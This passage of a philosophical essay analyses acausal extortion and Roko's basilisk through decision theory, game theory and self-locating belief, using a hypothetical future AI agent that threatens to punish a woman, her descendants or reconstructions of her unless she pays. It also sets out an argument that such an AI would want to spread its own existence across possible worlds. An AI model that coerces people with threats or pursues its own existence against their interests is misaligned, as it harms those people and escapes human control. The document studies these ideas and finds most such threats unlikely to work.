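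| A forecast that is right for 90 per cent of refusers and 90 per cent of compliers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8*eH* > *C* |
| A forecast of refusal for everybody | 1 | 1 | Never |

By this measure, a good forecast can be a better basis for a threat than poor records, but it works on fewer kinds of people. A causal Nora, like Alice, responds to records but ignores the forecast, because her payment can't affect it. An evidential Nora treats both the same way.

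### A predictor who goes by nationality

Logical and evidential decision theorists disagree about which forecasts matter to an agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a logical theory of the same name, on which a forecast matters to an agent only if it depends on her decision procedure. The paper illustrates this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green calculator instead.

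Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two answers subjunctive dependence. They allow the predictor to use a mental model of the player, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, so it doesn't have to build a working copy of her. They say that errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it.

Their example of a correlation that should not count is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes those who have it love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal lung cancer. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion causes cancer regardless of how she reasons. She still takes one box when a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

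Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by imagining that someone offers a causal decision theorist two ways to bind herself in advance. She would gladly bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes the forecast, since doing so would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, because it wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. A similar test for Nora's agent is whether a firm resolution she made in 2029 could change its forecast. It could if the agent reads posts in which she thinks aloud about threats, since the resolution would show up in them, but not if the agent goes by her year of birth.

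Much ordinary prediction is more like going by a year of birth. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), the philosopher William MacAskill uses this fact against the theory. He imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Another might go by the player's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box in the player's favourite colour, knowing that the player will struggle to leave it behind. None of these predictors runs the player's decision procedure or anything like it, but each can create a Newcomb problem by doing better than chance. MacAskill concludes that a functional decision theorist would take both boxes in most versions of the problem. He finds this awkward because the theory's appeal rests on taking one box, and the case for doing so never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

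To judge the objection, suppose there are equal numbers of Scottish and English players, and that 90 per cent of the Scots take one box while 90 per cent of the English take both. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and for no English player, so she is right 90 per cent of the time. A player who has forgotten where she comes from has an evidential reason to take one box, because doing so suggests that she is Scottish. A player who knows she is Scottish has no such reason, because her box is full whatever she does and she gets $1,001,000 by taking both.

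Several commenters on MacAskill's post therefore thought taking both boxes is plainly right in his case. One pointed out that an evidential decision theorist might agree, because an English player who takes one box has no chance of the million. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that some problems are Newcomb problems for an evidential reasoner but not for a functional one, and that Yudkowsky and Soares need not want to take one box in all of them. But he shared some of the worry and thought agents following functional decision theory would take both boxes more often than one would like. He also suggested that the dependence can be partial. If a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this partly explains why one of them takes both boxes, then when she imagines choosing differently, she should perhaps imagine the other readers doing so too. That might not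 be enough to change the prediction.

The replies seem right about nationality, and they show that the accuracy in Nora's condition has to be the agent's success rate among people who share everything she knows about herself, not its success rate over the whole population. If the agent forecasts her refusal from her age, country and occupation, it makes the same forecast whether she pays or not. Then *r* equals *f*, and neither an evidential nor a functional Nora has a reason to pay. A statistical model of people like her is enough to estimate whether a policy is worthwhile, but it can't replace a record of what she did.

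Yudkowsky and Soares mention an old defence of evidential decision theory that takes this further, the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells. It yields a version of the theory under which a player smokes and takes both boxes. A person who is inclined to smoke can notice the inclination before she acts, and her act is then no further evidence about the lesion. If this applies to Nora, the agent has to forecast how her deliberation will end. Knowing her inclinations isn't enough, since she knows them too.

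It is also hard to draw the line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. MacAskill imagines a simple physical process that affects what is in the box and that becomes more like a thinking predictor by tiny steps. At some step, a functional decision theorist has to switch from taking both boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that such a small change could matter. A commenter replied that sensible choices often switch suddenly. For example, a traveller choosing between two hotels will switch at some point if one slowly raises its price. This is a fair answer to the objection that the switch is sudden, but it doesn't explain at which step the switch should happen.

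MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about where it lies. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when a familiar one doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in the foreign country. One commenter thought the example easy to handle, because a simple relabelling turns each calculator's answers into the other's. Demski accepted that the general problem is a big challenge, since nobody has a satisfactory account of what else would be different if a decision procedure had given a different output.

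A behavioural model of Nora is one of these disputed cases. Suppose a program has learned from thousands of her messages how she responds to requests for money, without following the reasoning behind her responses. An evidential Nora would only need to know how often the program is right about people who know what she knows. A functional Nora would have to decide whether its forecast depends on what she is now deciding, and the theory doesn't yet specify how. Neither would require an emulation, though an accurate one would remove much of the functional Nora's doubt.

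### Forecasting by proof

An agent could also follow another agent's reasoning by proving what it will do. Andrew Critch, who has worked on the mathematics of such cases, recommends this approach because it avoids the endless nesting of mutual simulation. One example uses Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement "both agents cooperate", and let *y* be the statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". Each agent cooperates if it can prove *y*. The proof that both cooperate then takes six steps.

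1. If *x* is true, *y* is true, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
2. So if *x* is provable, *y* is provable.
3. If *y* is provable, both agents cooperate, because that is their rule, and *x* is true.
4. By steps 2 and 3, if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. This is *y*.
5. The argument has now proved *y*, so *y* is provable.
6. By step 3, both agents cooperate.

Neither agent has run the other, but each needs to know the other's rule. In more complicated cases, the search for a proof may take more computation than anyone has available.

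The argument is about cooperation and is hard to turn into a threat. It works because both agents have adopted a rule that makes *x* true once *y* is provable, and both prefer the outcome of the proof to what would happen without it. Suppose *x* is instead "Nora pays and the agent spares her". The agent might readily adopt its half of the rule. Nora would have to adopt the rule of paying if she can prove *y*, and she has no obvious reason to, since she would rather have no dealings with the agent. If her rule is to refuse whatever anyone can prove, step 3 fails, and so does the rest of the argument.

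### Cooperation between similar minds

Two agents may also be able to forecast each other because they think alike. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a game for 20 people who can't communicate. A player who cooperates adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, and a player who defects adds $5 to her own. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. But a player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. The organiser tells the players that he chose them because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

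Oesterheld argues that a player should cooperate if the similarity is close enough, because her cooperation makes it more likely that the others cooperate. The link between their choices can be fairly weak. Let *d* be the probability that another player cooperates if she does, minus the probability that the other player cooperates if she defects. Cooperating gains her 19 × $2 × *d* and costs her $5, so on evidential reasoning it is worthwhile when *d* is above about 0.13.

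Other evidence can remove the link. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker who has become almost perfect at forecasting the game tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so she has no evidential reason to cooperate unless she had already committed to it. Oesterheld accepts that real people are seldom as similar as his examples require and that they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices. He therefore applies the argument to distant parts of the universe, because nobody on Earth has any other evidence about their inhabitants.

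Similarity between Nora and the agent does little to help the agent threaten her. A machine built in the 2090s might think very differently from a human. Nora also gains nothing from the agent's threat, whereas Oesterheld's players cooperate because each would benefit if the others did the same. She is much more like the other 999 people who heard of the threat. If their choices are linked to hers, her refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, and so that compliance will not rise by the 3.5 points the policy needs. If Nora follows functional decision theory, she could think of herself as choosing for everyone who reasons as she does. That group would do best to refuse together if the agent adopts only policies that benefit it.

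### What happens when one player can simulate the other

The most detailed results about paying to predict another agent's choice come from game theory. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which one player can pay to run the other and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, a woman is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 in savings. If she does and the company has told the AI to behave honestly, she and the company each make $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, she loses her savings and the company takes $150,000. Without simulation, she expects theft and keeps her money in the bank, so neither side gains.

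If she can pay $7,000 to test the AI before deciding, there is an additional equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. The company cheats 7 per cent of the time. The woman tests the AI with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without testing. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The company can't cheat more often without losing her trust, and she doesn't test every time because the test costs as much as the information is worth. If the test becomes cheaper, she uses it no more often, but the company cheats less.

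Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, simulation that takes little enough effort makes such an improvement possible in every game where the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the simulated player. In other games, simulation can do harm. In one example, two people could build a successful business together, and one of them would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. If the other could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She foresees this and never joins the business, so both lose out.

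Their paper groups threats with games in which each player wants the other to back down, such as chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who learns by simulation that the other will go straight has to swerve. If the benefit of simulating outweighs the resources it takes, the equilibrium that favours the simulating driver disappears, leaving only the one that favours the simulated driver. The simulated driver in effect commits first, and the other has to adapt.

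This result does not apply to Nora's case. If it did, the agent would weaken its own position by simulating her, because it would find that she refuses, see that punishing her gains nothing, and leave her alone. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player always makes the best response to what it learns and never carries out a threat once it has no reason to. They say that this limits where their results apply. Nora's agent has a policy of carrying out such threats. They also assume that the simulation is perfect and predicts even the other player's random choices, which is far more than an agent could get from a dead woman's messages.

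## What the person must know about the agent

Alice could read Bob's program, but in 2030 Nora has only a friend's warning about a machine that nobody has built. Whether she should pay depends partly on *e*, her credence that the agent will exist and follow through. What she can know about the agent affects both how high *e* should be and whether the agent has any reason to follow through.

### Yudkowsky's objections

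In 2014 Yudkowsky argued on Reddit, for several separate reasons, that the basilisk doesn't work. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong guide for anxious readers, reprints his arguments.

The objection Yudkowsky called the most blatant is about follow-through, and it is why a Bob that follows causal decision theory never punishes Alice. Yudkowsky didn't rely on it, because he rejects that theory. He said that most arguments that rational players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma also count against this objection. A Bob that selects policies can escape it in that way.

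Yudkowsky also argued that even an agent that thinks its policy can influence Nora would rather bluff. If she pays because she expects punishment, the agent has her money. If she refuses anyway, punishing her only adds to its losses. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player convinces the other that she will cooperate if he does, and then defects. For the agent, defecting means frightening people like Nora and then not punishing them.

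The agent would have a reason not to bluff only if its target could see through a bluff. If Nora knew the agent's real policy, the agent could influence her only if that policy was to punish. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get into this position even on purpose, and he asked why anyone would want to. Two players who hope to cooperate have good reason to study each other, but a target who studies her blackmailer closely enough gives it a motive to carry out its threats.

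Applied to Nora, the whole argument is as follows.

1. Punishing Nora in 2100 uses up resources and can't change what she did.
2. So the agent has a reason to punish her only if having that policy makes her more likely to pay than bluffing would.
3. What she does depends on what she believes about the policy.
4. She would believe the same thing whether the agent was going to punish or was bluffing.
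5. So the policy of punishing makes her no more likely to pay, and the agent has no reason to adopt it.

Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles, which he wouldn't describe in case somebody found a way around them. Nobody else can evaluate these obstacles, so his public case depends mainly on the fourth premise.

### How often people would have to spot a bluff

In the earlier example, 1,000 people know of the threat, and the agent gains 50 units for each payment and loses 2 for each punishment. If half of these people believe the threat, and 20 per cent of the believers and 10 per cent of the others pay, the agent receives 150 payments, worth 7,500 units. An agent that carries out the threat then loses 1,700 units by punishing the 850 people who refused, while an agent that bluffs keeps the full 7,500. In both cases, fear produces 50 more payments than there would have been if nobody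 had believed the threat, and the punishment adds none.

Punishing can do better than bluffing only if more people would believe a real threat than would believe a bluff. If people recognise real threats and bluffs equally well, punishing does better when more than two-thirds would believe a real threat and less than one-third would believe a bluff. People in 2030 would therefore have to be right about the agent's policy more than two-thirds of the time.

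This threshold falls if believers respond more strongly. If everyone who believed the threat gave in, people would need to be right only about 51 per cent of the time. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* made a similar point without the numbers, asking why an AI wouldn't use torture if it raised the chance of cooperation even slightly. So Yudkowsky's argument works only if people's guesses are almost unconnected with what the agent will do, which is a stronger condition than knowing very little about it.

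Some of his allies accept that strong claim. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, a commenter recalled that someone had asked Nate Soares whether the chance that the agent would punish could be lower than one in 10²⁴, and Soares had said yes. The commenter's reason was that a superintelligence would know that the target had no way of telling.

Something has to link Nora's guess to the agent's policy. The agent's builders might read the same websites as she does and give it a fixed instruction to punish, but then the threat comes from the builders. Otherwise, she has to work out correctly how the agent will reason. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* claims that making a conditional deal with a future AI takes a detailed simulation of it, and that vaguely imagining one isn't enough. It offers the guess that such a simulation would need a brain at least the size of a planet.

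Horosphere, the LessWrong user who takes the basilisk seriously, thinks this requirement is too strong, because most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it punishes people, and the part that does might be a short argument that a human can follow. Someone who can't predict a chess engine's moves can still know that it values a queen above a pawn. Research on cooperation by proof gives this view some support, since an agent can prove a simple fact about another agent without simulating all of it.

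But a beginner can't tell whether a chess engine will sacrifice its queen in a particular position just from knowing that it values the queen. Nora may be right that the agent will want to exist and to have resources, but it could save resources by bluffing. Horosphere replies that on a logical decision theory, if the agent can think through the argument for punishing and then discard it, anyone who found the argument sound was mistaken. That seems right, so Nora can't establish the threat just by following the short argument. She would also have to know that the agent has no further reason to discard it.

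Nora's guess about the agent can change what she does even if the agent does nothing. Horosphere writes that, because of the basilisk, they wouldn't work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) even if they could contribute. If an agent like Nora's ever exists, it will already have any benefit from that decision, and punishing somebody can't add to it.

Another commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such threats probably fail between humans and AIs, but worries that the argument from ignorance will no longer apply once advanced AI exists. If Nora could ask a very capable AI how a later one will reason, she might learn enough to give the later one a reason to punish her, so she would still be better off not asking.

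### A policy of refusing threats

Nora could also make herself a poor target by refusing threats as a matter of policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a paper on how an ideal agent should choose, illustrates this with a case called counterfactual blackmail, in which the blackmailer can predict the victim's response. A victim who considers only the acts open to her pays, because refusing would be worse. The blackmailer foresees this and threatens her. A victim who compares policies sees that a policy of refusing would prevent the threat. The paper adds that even a victim who chooses act by act would give something up to bind herself to refuse if her source code were about to be stolen.

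Nora doesn't have to be perfectly firm. With the figures for the 1,000 people, she only has to keep her chance of giving in below about 4 per cent. With Bob's figures of $1 million and $10,000, the limit is about 1 per cent. The less the punishment costs compared with the payment, the firmer she has to be.

Nora may benefit from being the worse predictor. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats more or less likely, reports an argument that opaque AI systems which can predict humans perfectly are at a disadvantage, because a human can make a commitment that the AI can verify, which is like moving first, while the AI can't show the human that it has made one. The essay doesn't settle whether better prediction on both sides would favour the threatener or the target. Nora's advantage also depends on surviving records of how firm she was. Without them, the agent may treat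 her as an average case.

Refusing is harder to defend once a threat has arrived. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who criticises functional decision theory, discusses a blackmail case in which, under the theory, the victim should reveal the secret himself. In his account, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent who has it. A victim already holding the blackmailer's letter can object that refusing will leave him worse off than paying, and that the letters he never received don't help him now. Defenders of refusal on LessWrong reply that a reliable predictor wouldn't have sent a refuser the letter. If a refuser gets one anyway, the blackmailer wasn't responding to his policy, so the usual reason for refusing doesn't apply.

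How reliable the predictor has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose it threatens only people it expects to pay and is wrong with probability *ε*. A person who would pay receives a threat with probability 1 − *ε* and loses *C*. A person who would refuse receives one with probability *ε* and loses *H*. Refusing is then the better policy when

*εH* < (1 − *ε*)*C*.

If *C* is $1,000 and *H* is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is better only if *ε* is below about 0.1 per cent. So refusing is not always best for someone facing a severe punishment and a fallible predictor. The calculation does not account for the further threats that paying encourages, and it applies to a victim who has a letter. Nothing that happened to Nora in 2030 shows that an agent selected her.

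No one has proved that refusing all threats is the right policy in general. In his 2010 reply to Roko, quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky said there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail. He admitted that a formal proof would require a more developed version of his theory. According to LessWrong's contributors, no one has yet solved the problem of defining a blackmail-free equilibrium.

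One difficulty is defining blackmail. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a paper on why an AI might change its own goals, considers two players dividing $100. One of them won't settle for less than $80. This looks close to blackmail, but it is hard to say how it differs from insisting on $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An AI that tried to make itself immune to blackmail might no longer be able to bribe some of its enemies to become its allies.

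Yudkowsky has suggested a way to handle excessive demands without a sharp cutoff. If two people have to divide $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6, the other should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 then earns slightly less on average than asking for a fair $5. The 4 per cent limit on Nora's chance of giving in works the same way. But both rules depend on a baseline. The players have to agree that $5 is fair, and Nora's rule assumes she is entitled to be left alone without giving anything in return.

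The agent might also commit first, binding itself to punish refusers before it considers how they would respond. Nora's policy then can't remove its reason for punishing. This gives each side a motive to commit before learning about the other, which writers on LessWrong call a commitment race. Yudkowsky thinks such races happen only between agents who foolishly give way to anyone who seems committed. Another LessWrong writer is less confident and suspects that none of the known kinds of simple decision procedure would do well among many agents who can study each other and make commitments.

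### The fidelity dilemma

*Roko's basilisk* gives worried readers an argument that refusing protects them whether the agent's reconstruction is good or bad. For Nora, the argument goes as follows.

1. Nora refuses all acausal threats.
2. The agent's reconstruction of her either shows this or doesn't.
3. If it does, the agent sees that threatening her is pointless and leaves her alone.
4. If it doesn't, the reconstruction is not Nora, and harming it doesn't harm her.
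5. Therefore, the agent never harms Nora.

The first premise is false of people who would give in. RationalWiki's editors accept that such people exist, and say the debate would never have begun if some LessWrong users hadn't convinced themselves that they were being blackmailed. An agent that faithfully reconstructed one of these people would find that the threat works. They lose their money but avoid the punishment, because they pay. An agent that could identify such people perfectly would never have to punish anyone, so it would have no use for a reconstruction that could suffer. The people who paid would have no evidence that it was not bluffing.

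The third premise assumes that the agent studies Nora before deciding how to treat her. An agent already committed to punishing all refusers would still punish Nora if a reconstruction showed her refusing. It might have adopted this policy for its effect on all 1,000 people, and Nora's refusal changes the compliance rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Whether the policy is worth adopting depends far more on how many others refuse.

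The fourth premise is also doubtful, because the agent can use a model to choose whom to threaten without punishing the model itself. The agent made a profit by threatening the 100 people picked out with the crude model, even though 85 of them refused. The model was wrong about all 85, but the agent punishes the people themselves if they are still alive in 2100. If they have died, it might punish their grandchildren or a separate reconstruction made for the purpose.

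A careful agent would allow for such mistakes before relying on a model, but in that example the policy benefits the agent despite them. The dilemma protects Nora only from an agent that examines her individually and accurately before it commits. Yudkowsky's argument covers more cases, because the group policy and the crude model both benefit the agent only if people respond differently to a real threat than to a bluff.

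### The case that such threats could still work

LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user worried about acausal threats roughly once a month, according to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, and answering one version of the worry often leads to a question about another. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, for example, starts from the impression that humans and superintelligences can't make such threats to each other, but describes a scenario that seems to need a separate answer.

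Horosphere has made the most sustained recent case for taking the basilisk seriously, in a 2025 question to LessWrong's users and a post in April 2026. They had dismissed the basilisk on causal grounds, with some unease, but it made sense to them after they learned about functional decision theory. They would accept "a merely very powerful counterargument" instead of a proof that it fails, but they think nobody has given one.

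Unlike Roko's agent, the one in Horosphere's version isn't benevolent. It wants to exist in as large a share of possible worlds as it can, which would help with almost any goal.

1. A future AI would probably want to make its own existence more likely.
2. Humans and the AI can both consider the same simple question, whether the AI should punish people who didn't help to create it.
3. If the answer is yes, humans who work it out will expect punishment, and some of them will help.
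4. So an AI that reasons to this answer will exist in more possible worlds than one that doesn't.

Horosphere admits that the answer "no" might support itself in the same way. If humans and AIs both conclude that the AI won't punish, nobody helps out of fear, so it has no reason to punish. Horosphere favours "yes" because the idea already deeply disturbs many people. But their fear exists whatever any future AI does, so it doesn't show that the AI would gain anything by punishing. One commenter said there is no objective answer and that people choose whether to create the incentive to punish by acting on such thoughts. Horosphere doubted that everyone always has that choice.

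Another commenter disputed whether an AI would come to reason like this. Suppose an AI starts out following causal decision theory. It can see that other agents will predict its behaviour, and that it would gain from being an agent that keeps promises and carries out threats. It therefore has a causal reason to change how it decides. But the change can affect only predictions made afterwards. If the AI changes itself in 2100, it has no reason to start honouring threats that people imagined in 2030. Horosphere replied that an AI might have learned a timeless theory before it became very capable and then have no reason to switch back. It might also care about how common it is across possible worlds, which it could influence without sending a signal to the past. The commenter answered that learning about a theory doesn't make an agent follow it. So the threat depends on how somebody builds or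 trains the AI, which Nora also doesn't know.

Horosphere also responds to the objection that punishment uses too many resources. The agent could carry out the threat in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the worlds where it exists. If it punished in one world in a hundred, it would use a hundredth as many resources on average. But Nora's expected loss from refusing would also be a hundredth as great, unless the agent made each punishment worse. And she would still have to be able to tell this policy from one of never punishing.

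### Rival agents

Nora can easily imagine a second agent that will punish everyone who paid the one her friend described. *Roko's basilisk* compares this to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because a chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The objection is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for worshipping out of self-interest. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposing AI, and in 2020 Roko said that his proposal fails for the same reason as Pascal's.

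Suppose both agents would have complete records of what Nora did and would punish her equally severely. Let *e*₁ be her credence that there will be an agent that punishes refusal, and *e*₂ her credence that there will be one that punishes payment. She has a reason to pay only if

(*e*₁ − *e*₂)*H* > *C*.

The two threats cancel out only if the credences are very nearly equal. If the punishment is as bad as losing $10 million and paying costs $1,000, a difference of just over one in 10,000 makes paying worthwhile. So the objection is weak if Nora has any good reason to think one agent is more likely than the other.

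Horosphere thinks there is such a reason, because an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to, and because so many people have heard of the simple basilisk that future AIs might settle on that version without communicating. Critics replied that being famous on the internet in 2030 doesn't make an AI with a particular set of goals more likely to be built. They also pointed out that helping one possible AI to exist makes others less likely, so the others would have the same motive to punish that help.

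This reply works even if every possible agent wants to exist. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely candidates will be built, and it will punish everyone who didn't pay its builders. If Nora pays one group of builders, she removes only a tenth of the danger. Paying all ten groups removes all the danger but costs ten times as much, and the payments may do little to help any group win.

Horosphere has suggested in reply that AIs from many different civilisations could form a coalition to reward, or at least spare, creators who built a kind of AI that was not peculiar to their own planet. Threats from such a coalition wouldn't cancel out. One critic thought that AIs with strange goals would differ as much from each other as from AIs that care about people, and so would have no special reason to join forces. If they did, Nora would have to know what the coalition wanted and whether it would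 follow through.

*Roko's basilisk*, on RationalWiki, lists conditions that must all hold for the threat to work, including that the AI comes into existence, can simulate a close copy of the target, and has nothing better to do with the resources. Six independent conditions with a 10 per cent chance each would give a combined probability of one in a million. But some of the conditions don't apply to every kind of threat. An agent that punishes living people or grandchildren doesn't have to simulate anyone, so the list makes acausal threats in general look less likely than they are. Estimates in the 2025 discussion differed enormously. One commenter put the chance that his own actions would lead to his being resurrected and tortured at about one in ten billion, while Horosphere thought that responding to the basilisk almost certainly changed the chance of something significant by more than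 one in a thousand.

If there are many powerful agents, they might also restrain each other. *Acausal normalcy* argues that an agent capable of acausal bargaining would deal with a society of others, which could agree on norms and refuse to trade with those who broke them. These might include a norm against threats, since carrying out a threat leaves everyone involved worse off. Horosphere doubts that humans would benefit, because powerful minds might apply their norms only to those able to take part in such bargaining, much as people exclude the animals they eat from their agreements. But if humans can't take part because they don't understand how these agents decide, they also can't tell a real threat from a bluff, so the agents have no reason to carry out a threat.

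## Whether the person could already be the reconstruction

Nora may not care about copies of herself, but the agent could still threaten her by running copies of her as she was in 2030 and torturing each one that refuses. If she can't rule out being one of these copies, she has to fear for herself.

If Nora is one of the duplicates, her refusal will cause her own torture. A Nora who follows causal decision theory therefore has the same sort of reason to comply as she would if a robber stood in front of her. The agent gains only from the original's payment, because a duplicate's money is simulated. Its plan works only if the original, in 2030, thinks she may be a duplicate.

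### Dr. Evil's message

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who or where one is, or what time it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can believe every word of both without realising that he is the man in the biography. Nora could likewise know exactly how many duplicates the agent will make and still wonder whether she is one of them.

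The best-known case of this kind is in Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the Moon and plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to him that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and both are now reading this message. If Dup does what Dr. Evil would do to deactivate the real battlestation and surrender within ten minutes, the Force will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him.

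The Force can't reach Dr. Evil, and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Before the message came, he might have thought he should ignore any such message, and that a duplicate who mistook himself for Dr. Evil would be unlucky. Elga thinks that once he has read it, he should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

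Dr. Evil remembers being Dr. Evil, but Elga argues that these memories can't show him that he isn't Dup, because Dup has them too. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is spending the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no previous waking, but he can't conclude that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

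Elga states the general principle in terms of centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a designated individual and time, so it represents one completely specific situation that somebody could be in. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and their designated individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states at the designated times, with the same apparent memories and experiences that feel the same. The principle, which he calls Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence."

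Without the requirement that both belong to the same possible world, you would have to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat, in some world where such a brain has your experiences, as an ordinary person. Elga calls that absurd. Nora can therefore accept indifference and still doubt that anyone will ever duplicate her. The principle applies only to how she should divide her credence assuming that someone will.

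### The argument from a coin toss

Elga argues for the principle with three cases about a man named Al, who knows all the arrangements in advance. In Duplication, researchers copy Al and his surroundings while he sleeps, and he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Toss & Duplication is the same, except that the researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and the result does not affect the copying. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes in the second case.

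1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
2. On the assumption that he is Al, it should still be 10 per cent, because the toss has nothing to do with who he is.
3. On the assumption that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again be 10 per cent.

By claims 2 and 3, "heads and Al" is one ninth as likely as either "tails and Al" or "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since they add up to 90 per cent, each has a probability of 45 per cent. "Heads and Al" has a probability of 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Al's total credence that he is Al is therefore 50 per cent.

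Elga defends the third claim with a case called Coma, in which the researchers toss a coin that is nine times as likely to land tails as heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga thinks that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because Al knew that someone would wake in this state however it landed. If the person who wakes trusts his memories instead, he will conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. But he would conclude the same after tails, so he would probably be wrong.

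The physicist Alan Guth and two colleagues think this argument is circular. As Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, point out, the person who wakes in Coma knows that his identity and the toss go together. How likely he should think heads is therefore depends on how likely he already thought it was that he is Al. If that credence was *s*, Bayes' theorem gives heads a probability of

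0.1*s* / (0.1*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*)).

This is 10 per cent only if *s* is one-half, which is what Elga set out to prove. If *s* is 90 per cent, the probability of heads rises to 50 per cent, which is consistent with the rest of the case. Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that the argument isn't circular if one accepts the third claim because it is plausible in its own right. They agreed, but they don't find the claim plausible in that way. They still consider equal credences reasonable for someone with no reason to favour either identity.

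Their criticism doesn't make Dr. Evil much safer. If torture is bad enough, he should surrender even if he thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that he is Dup.

### Weatherson's objections and Builes's replies

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, challenges the principle more broadly. He notes that many philosophers think a person's evidence depends partly on her surroundings, not only on how things seem to her. On such a view, Dr. Evil's evidence may include the fact that he is on the Moon, which Dup's can't. He can then be confident that he isn't Dup, even though Dup feels just as confident. David Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, answers this objection by applying the principle only to situations compatible with one's evidence, whatever the right theory of evidence is. This saves the principle but weakens the threat, because if seeing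 a kitchen in 2030 gives the original Nora evidence that it is 2030, she can ignore the duplicates.

Weatherson mainly objects that Elga confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to put a precise number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Al's ignorance of who he is resembles the nuclear case. Al could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of exactly one-half.

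He also uses this idea against Coma. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane, who knows nothing about the horses, hears that he has won. Before hearing this, she could give the die a one-in-six chance of having landed on 2. Now she knows that it landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Similarly, Al's firm 10 per cent for heads may become vague once he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

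Builes replies that any particular range is as arbitrary as any particular number. The least arbitrary choice would be the whole range from 0 to 1, but on the usual interpretation, someone who adopts it isn't more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is Al. Builes also argues directly for equal credences. Suppose two people with the same evidence know that one of them is about to be tortured, and each thinks it is probably the other. They then disagree about who is in danger despite having the same information. If each gives the two possibilities equal credence, they agree.

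In another of Weatherson's cases, Morgan learns that she has infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number she can't see. If she gives every number the same credence, as the principle requires, each gets zero, yet she is certain that she has one of them. This breaks countable additivity, a standard rule of probability that requires the probabilities of the separate numbers to add up to one. Builes would rather give up the rule than the principle, though he also offers a version of the principle that covers only finite numbers of duplicates.

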